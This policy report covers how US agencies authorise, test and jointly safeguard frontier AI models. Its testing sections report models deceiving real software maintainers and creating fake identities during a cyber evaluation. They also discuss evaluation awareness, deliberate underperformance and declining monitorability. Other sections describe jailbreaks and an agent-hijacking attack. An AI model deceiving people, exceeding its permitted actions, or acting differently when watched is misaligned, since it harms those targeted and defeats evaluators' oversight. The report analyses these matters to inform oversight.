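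DoD has been inconsistent about how much such tests can establish. In the March 2026 memo that justified excluding Anthropic, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The court pointed out that the government had not explained in its record why testing before deployment would miss them. Michael's worry is reasonable in general, since no set of prompts can rule out a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, but the government conceded in court that it applies equally to every other company's model.

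Testing on realistic tasks also catches more ordinary problems that a review of firewalls and encryption would miss. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Supplying the model directly or through a partner

Claude did not pass the gates in order. Palantir announced its IL6 service with Claude in November 2024, seven months before Claude was authorised for the less sensitive IL4 and IL5. Palantir could do this because it already had an accredited environment. According to Carroll, when an application runs on a platform such as Palantir's Foundry, the platform can meet more than 80 percent of the required security controls, and the application's own team handles the rest. Working through a partner is therefore a much faster way for a young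 AI company to get onto classified networks.

A provider that works through a partner has a weaker legal position. Palantir and the other platform partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so if the military had broken it, Anthropic would ordinarily have had to raise the matter with its partners. Working through a partner also does not protect a provider from government action. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk legally excluded it from national security systems as both a contractor and a subcontractor.

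OpenAI deals with DoD directly, which gives it a say in the terms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's tools would run in classified settings only on cloud networks and not on "edge" servers, which sit close to where the military operates. A provider without its own contract could ask for such a limit, but would depend on its partner to get it.

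A provider that supplies its model directly to the military does not automatically learn how the military uses it. Anthropic cannot see DoD's prompts whether it delivers Claude to the department or to a prime contractor, and monitoring on classified systems needs separate arrangements. A provider may instead learn about the military's use through conversations. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and Amodei had already told DoD that Anthropic had no objection.

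The partner also determines how easily a model can be replaced. Michael told reporters that by September 2026 DoD had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and had finished moving Palantir's Maven "months ago". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven's users were by then working with ChatGPT and Grok. The arrangement that let DoD adopt Claude quickly also let it remove Claude without replacing the whole platform.

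### The eight companies chosen in May 2026

The War Department announced agreements under which eight companies "will provide resources to deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7. It gave no selection criteria and described no tests. Breaking Defense went further than the announcement, writing that the companies' AI was "now approved" for those levels. An agreement of this kind does not replace an ATO, and the companies were at very different stages of authorisation.

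| Company | What it offers | Known use by DoD |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini models and cloud services | Gemini on GenAI.mil since December 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT models | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil since August 2026, and on Maven by September |
| SpaceX | Grok models | Grok on GenAI.mil since August 2026, and on Maven by September |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | None specified in the announcement |
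| AWS | Cloud services | Already hosted Claude for Palantir's government customers |
| Oracle | Cloud services | None specified in the announcement |
| NVIDIA | Chips and AI software | None specified in the announcement |
| Reflection | Open-weight models, still in development | None specified in the announcement |

OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) reached agreements for classified work in late February 2026, according to the dates in Warren's letter. Their models appeared on the unclassified GenAI.mil about six months later. Classified agreements can come first because officials authorise each system separately, and a delay on one need not hold up another.

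Reflection's deal is harder to explain, because the company had released no model. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), it planned to publish a frontier model later in the year with open weights, which anyone can download. TechSpot quoted a Reflection spokeswoman who described the deal modestly, as a "shared understanding" and "a first step".

DoD was most likely reserving a future supplier. Michael had called open source "a new effort" for the department. Open weights would suit his wish to avoid dependence on one company, because an agency with its own copy of a model can keep running it whatever the developer decides. That would be a sensible reason to sign an agreement early, but it would not justify DoD calling Reflection one of the world's leading frontier AI companies before anyone outside could try its models.

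### Attempts to speed things up

Hegseth now treats slow authorisation as an operational risk. His department introduced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025, after officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the old Risk Management Framework. The construct has five phases and favours automation and continuous monitoring over periodic paperwork, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. It keeps the ATO, which appears alongside continuous monitoring in the DOD CIO's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*.

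Congress also required DoD, in section 1521 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, to set deadlines for ATO decisions, offer appeals when they stall and justify delays in writing. The section does not cover the intelligence agencies. FedRAMP is automating its reviews under a programme called 20x, which applies only to unclassified services.

Part of the case for faster authorisation is that delays can weaken security. An official may take the blame for approving a system that later leaks, but nobody holds the official responsible for the harm a delay causes, so useful fixes wait. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that he believed civilians had died because software corrections were stuck in the ATO process. An AWS employee said the process also keeps the company from bringing its newer, more secure designs to its classified clouds.

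Going without these models also slows officials' work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. DoD told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). Neither example includes a check on the quality of the results.

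Warren finds the pace "alarming" because DoD has not told Congress what testing and safeguards are in place. She objects that the department measures success by volume of use, such as the 1.3 million staff who used GenAI.mil in its first five months. Even Carroll, who wants much faster approvals, rejects a Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip assessment before authorisation, because a fine cannot undo a leak of sensitive data.

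Agencies could cut much of the delay without reducing scrutiny. In a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects, some took up to 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to a portal. Teams also spend months finding an official with the authority to approve their system. Carroll proposes publishing who can authorise what and which controls matter most. That would help new AI companies more than most reforms so far, which mainly benefit companies already inside the system. The improvement will be hard to measure, though, because she found no baseline figures for how long an ATO takes.

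Her proposal to make one ATO valid across the military and the intelligence agencies, with exceptions for systems such as nuclear command, is riskier for AI. Encryption that works for the Air Force should work for the Army, but a model that drafts supply orders well may still misread intercepted messages. An agency can therefore safely reuse another's evidence about the cloud while running its own tests of the model.

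## Testing a model with government agencies before release

An agency usually tests a model on its own tasks after the provider has finished the model, and often after the public has started using it. The US government also has two ways to examine a model earlier. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies, and a voluntary framework lets developers offer models to a group of security agencies. President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, and it was finished in August. Neither arrangement gives the government legal power to stop a release. Ten days after the order, however, an export control letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users.

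### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI now has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two oldest, from 2024, have been renegotiated. NIST attributed this to the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. The ordinary version might refuse to answer a question about making a weapon, which would prevent testers from measuring how much the model could help someone make one. Testers need to measure this because those refusals would not stop a thief who copied the weights or a user who found a good jailbreak.

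Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it presumably depends on partner agencies for much of the classified work.

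By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many models the evaluations covered or whether any result had delayed or changed a release.

CAISI is now called CAISSI, in line with the president's order to write "Super Intelligence". Its mandate, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre needs no agreement to assess an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, but it can't start until the model is released.

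The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the 2024 agreements: they left out some frontier developers, and they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The May additions reduced the number of developers left out. The lack of transparency makes it hard for anyone outside government to tell a demanding evaluation from a quick one.

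### Two published tests from Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests models before release, has published accounts that better show what such an evaluation involves. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of those two OpenAI models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in, so each model had to find and exploit a real weakness without human help. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

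Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, which was AISI's hardest network to date. The result is strong evidence of what someone could do with an unrestricted copy. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do, because the public versions have safeguards, and AISI warns against interpreting it that way.

During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The testers had again switched off important safeguards, and had given the models internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software.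 AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around October 1, after tightening internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). CAISI also receives models with their safeguards removed, so developers have good reason to ask it for similar precautions before handing one over.

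### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump gave the Treasury, DoD (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to set up the second channel. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only has to be consulted. For a developer that chooses to take part, section 3 of the White House order lays out the following sequence:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
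2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether it exceeds the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in DoD as appropriate.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
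4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Trump's order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a model could spend 30 days with the government and then several more weeks with partners. The order also sets no minimum for the government stage, so a developer could offer a few days and still comply.

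The threshold is based only on cyber capability. A model that was exceptionally helpful for building a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the government would have to identify the danger through CAISI.

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Risks tested | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
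| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Models included | Those of developers with an agreement | Those above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part |

The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, relies on existing budgets, and leaves the resources and roles for building the benchmark unclear. The 30-day review could also be too short to find some risks. Participating companies may get closer help with security but may also face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

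Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This may be a smaller concession than it looks. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a scheme without authority from an existing or new statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that a workable mandatory system would need the benchmark, because it can measure when a model has become dangerous. The clause also restricts only section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves all of the agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's control over exports.

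### The August 2026 framework

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met the August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Accounts differ on whether the framework was final. An official had told CBS News that it was (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the companies were reviewing a current draft and might meet again.

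Public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would review the models. They reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems the testers find.

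During the review, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Nolan also cites a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which she takes to mean the developer's own employees. Companies often use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and most proposals for oversight do not cover that period. Limiting staff access would partly address this, but it could also hinder the engineers who have to repair the model.

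Open-weight models appear to be excluded. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Developers of open-weight models may benefit from facing fewer hurdles, or they may lose customers who prefer a government-reviewed model. Some told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so early testing is more valuable for open models. Including them could have brought in American developers such as Reflection, whose planned open-weight model would apparently fall outside the framework. The Chinese developers that worry Washington most would have been unlikely to volunteer even then.

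The best-documented reviews took place before the framework was finished. The government worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Much less is public about reviews since August.

On September 10 the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request and sued, and the government responded with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". It was still unpublished by October 13, and Conner (2026), in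 *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. In September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the two companies might keep new models from AISI, but by December AISI had tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2.

### Whether the framework should be secret

When Axios published *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House declined to comment on the decision. Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. The case for secrecy therefore has to be inferred.

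The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the tasks were public, they could end up in a model's training data, and a high score would be weaker evidence of its ability. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the tasks which methods of attack American agencies consider most promising. Developers need some confidentiality too, since they would be giving officials access to unreleased products. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors, which is a reason to protect what companies submit.

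None of this is a reason to keep the procedure secret. The government could publish the kinds of model covered, the length of each stage, the way it chooses trusted partners and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so the White House could publish the framework, though the order doesn't require it to.

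Critics with very different politics have objected. In a post on X that Nolan quotes, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Representative Lori Trahan wants frontier AI to be overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions people can see and question, and she has co-sponsored a bill to do this, the FRONTIER Act.

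The choice of trusted partners is the part most open to abuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets its own party use a powerful model before an election while the other party has to wait. The center has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it difficult to discover under a secret procedure. Publishing a list of partners, or at least the criteria for choosing them, would make such abuse much harder.

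### How voluntary the system is

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person access, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported that night.

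The government imposed a condition that Anthropic could meet in time only by withdrawing the models from Americans. American customers therefore lost access, even though the government had not ordered the withdrawal.

The concern was that users could get around the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way to reach the models' unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not check which side was right. Some suspected that officials had singled Anthropic out because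 of its dispute with DoD.

The legal basis was also new. Commerce often sends private letters requiring licences for particular exports, such as chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Lutnick cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. He treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

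The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30, he told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* gives the same date.

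OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The company said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

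The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress both conclude that the United States now has licensing in practice. Their case is strong but incomplete. The published accounts trace the letter to a jailbreak and don't suggest that Anthropic had refused to submit a model for review. The government was still urging Meta to submit its models in late June, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), and there is no public sign that it punished the company. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

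A developer can probably still decline to join the framework, but it is much less free to release a very capable model against the government's wishes. If it skips the review, it can't know whether the Commerce Department will send a letter after launch, when switching off the model is most expensive and hurts paying customers, so a cautious company will ask first even if nobody has threatened it.

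Companies now face some of the burden of licensing without the published standard, deadline for decisions and right of appeal that an ordinary licensing system would have. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to pass a law to create such a process.

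### What the tests can miss

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, for example by giving it an opportunity to deceive them. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may behave worse on an agency's network than its test results suggest.

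The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behaviour as a result. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring that with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

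Neither number shows whether the model behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. Researchers at OpenAI write that awareness of being tested has already affected current models' results on alignment evaluations.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July evaluation in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count bad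 behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model appeared to think nothing was real. This is sensible advice for military customers, because a model on a classified network could make the same mistake about a real target.

The problem affects some tests more than others. The NSA's benchmark and much of CAISI's work measure what a model can do. A model cannot easily fake breaking into a network, but it could fail on purpose, so a high score on a capability test is more trustworthy than a low one. In alignment tests, good behaviour is the result a model could most easily fake. An agency that plans to connect a model to classified files needs both kinds of test, and should put less weight on a good alignment result than on a poor one.

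Testers can look for deliberate failure or pretence by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

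Tests without safeguards also can't show how well the safeguards work. In the Fable and Mythos case, officials already knew that the models had strong cyber abilities, and a way around the safeguards caused the alarm. To find such a bypass before release, the government would need to try to jailbreak the finished product as well as test the unrestricted model. CAISI's agreements allow it to continue testing after release, which helps because outsiders keep finding new jailbreaks.

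A government customer may also receive a different version of the model from the one CAISI or the NSA examined. Claude Gov, for example, is separate from the commercial Claude. Before an agency relies on a pre-release result, it should ask the provider which version the testers had, which safeguards were on, and what has changed since. It can then repeat the most important tests in its own system, using tasks as close to its ordinary work as possible so that the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

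## Sharing threat information and building safeguards together

When tests show that a model could help someone build a weapon, often neither the government nor the provider can build a defence alone. Agencies know which questions a weapons designer needs answered and how foreign hackers work, but much of that knowledge is classified. Providers have the model, the engineers who can change it, and customers' conversations with it, but they can't simply pass those conversations to the government because customers expect privacy.

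The two sides have therefore looked for ways to cooperate without sharing most of their secrets. Projects with a narrow task have produced the clearest public results. DoD's broader channels have produced far fewer public results, though some of their work may be classified.

### From nuclear secrets to a shareable list

The best documented joint safeguard is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 the NNSA began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. According to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testers wanted to know whether people could misuse the model to develop weapons, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. They worked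 in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

After a year, the NNSA's staff had a good idea of what a worrying conversation with Claude looked like, but they could not tell Anthropic everything they knew. Instead, they gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic explains that the NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that the company's team could receive. Anthropic could then learn what to look for without learning all the weapons science behind it. But the company probably can't extend the list by itself when a new model creates new risks, so it will keep needing the NNSA.

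Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time. To test it on prompts whose correct labels they already knew, they used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 and quotes a spokesperson explaining that the company avoided real conversations to protect privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results, and the two repeated this after each round of changes.

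Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign.

### What those rates mean in real traffic

The published figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). If the figures cover about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

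The false-alarm rate of zero is based on only 80 harmless conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one in every hundred would still flag none in a sample that size about 45% of the time.

The difference between 0% and 1% matters because harmful conversations are far rarer in real traffic than they were in the test. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude's users hold a million conversations on nuclear subjects and that 100 of these are attempts to get help with a weapon. At the tested detection rate, the classifier catches 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on the other rate:

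| False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. In the test, where most prompts were harmful, more than 99% of flags would have been correct at the same rate. Perfect detection would catch only five more harmful conversations in this example, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would give reviewers about 5,000 fewer harmless ones to read.

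Anthropic did not give either rate for real use, but it reported running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. The false-alarm rate in practice was therefore above zero, and it probably rises whenever ordinary people have a reason to talk about these weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these ones as harmless. If a second stage like this removed 99% of the false alarms in the bottom row of the table and kept all the correct flags, about half of the remaining flags would be correct.

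The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration, but the testers were sending deliberately worrying prompts. Anthropic also describes its artificial prompts as clear examples, and a patient user who hides the purpose of each question would be harder to catch.

Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition to its safeguards. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA.

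### Finding and fixing faults in 2025

The nuclear project took more than a year, but CAISI and Britain's AISI worked to a faster schedule on products that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release or had just released. Both companies described this work on September 12, 2025, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

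| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the institutes tested | Security of ChatGPT Agent (CAISI); safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (AISI) | Filters against jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (both) |
| Access | Early access to ChatGPT Agent for CAISI; for AISI, unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the safety monitors | Unreleased safeguards, models with anything from no protection to full protection, design documents, known weaknesses and live classifier scores |
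| Contact | Meetings about once a week with AISI | Daily contact in critical phases |
| Repair time | One business day for CAISI's two findings; not given for AISI's | Not given |
| Main changes | Security fixes, better monitoring, retrained classifiers and stricter enforcement | Patches, better detection of disguised requests and a redesign of the safeguards |

ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer and use websites on a user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it, and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites.

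OpenAI could repair these faults in a day partly because it runs the product itself. A copy on a classified network would probably get the same repair later.

AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round of attacks. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. An attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during its development, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account before the attack was ready.

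The safeguards could still be broken, and protection now depended on someone noticing the warnings. OpenAI can watch for them on its commercial service, but may not be able to on a classified network.

Anthropic made its most significant change after a universal jailbreak avoided its standard detection methods. The company decided that a patch would leave similar attacks possible, so it redesigned the safeguards. Government testers also built an automated system that improves an attack step by step, and Anthropic was still using the results to strengthen its defences when it published the post.

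Most of what the public knows about this work comes from the two companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details, as AISI did. Neither company published success rates for the same attacks before and after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much the safeguards improved. Md Raz, a doctoral student who researches AI security, offered some independent support in CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, saying that in his experience commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release.

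In the United States, this work can continue under CAISI's agreements with developers, which NIST says also support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements.

### DoD's contracts and working group

In DoD's July 2025 contracts with four AI companies, the two sides promised to brief each other. The Intercept reports that the contracts allow both unclassified and classified briefings. The information-sharing provision also lets DoD share its "benchmarks datasets", which are collections of test questions based on its own tasks, and its plans for future AI adoption. Google was to tell DoD how US adversaries use AI, since a company with a large commercial service may know things about this that an intelligence agency does not.

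Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also agreed to take part in tabletop exercises with DoD, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what each of them would do. For example, they might decide who would switch off a compromised model on a classified network and who would tell the commanders relying on it. The public contract documents do not specify which scenarios DoD had in mind.

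The contracts produced prototypes that became the basis for AI tools on DoD's classified networks. The evidence for the information-sharing is weaker. The companies promised briefings and exercises in the contracts, but The Intercept's account does not identify any exercise that took place or any change that resulted from one. Later versions list additional work for the companies, which the government has redacted.

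DoD also planned a working group of leading AI developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI announced the plan on March 2, 2026, in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and said it would take part. The company expected the group to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Such a group could be useful because the companies in a deployment depend on each other. A cloud provider could warn a model's developer about a weakness in the servers holding the model, or DoD could describe a new threat to all the companies at once. But OpenAI's update shows only an intention to meet. It gives no date for a first meeting and does not name the other members, so it is unclear whether DoD would invite Anthropic, which DoD was then excluding from its supply chain.

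### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The newest and most public channel is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and helps get them fixed. In a part of Executive Order 14409 separate from the model reviews, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is a response to AI models that can find software flaws much faster than people can repair them.

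The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. The Treasury manages it, with support from DoD and CISA. Officials planned to use closed commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

Gold Eagle screens incoming reports, removes duplicates and helps confirm that the flaws are real. Qualifying reports become cases in VINCE, an existing platform that CISA uses to coordinate disclosure with the software's makers (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). A team of government and industry engineers then works on the most urgent repairs, according to an official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.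 Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination mechanism and reports that Anthropic was expected to join.

Officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and validating flaws, but it is unclear whether it has made anyone safer. The White House did not say how many flaws had been received, confirmed or repaired. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that its value was still uncertain. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told the outlet that the government should record a baseline now "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

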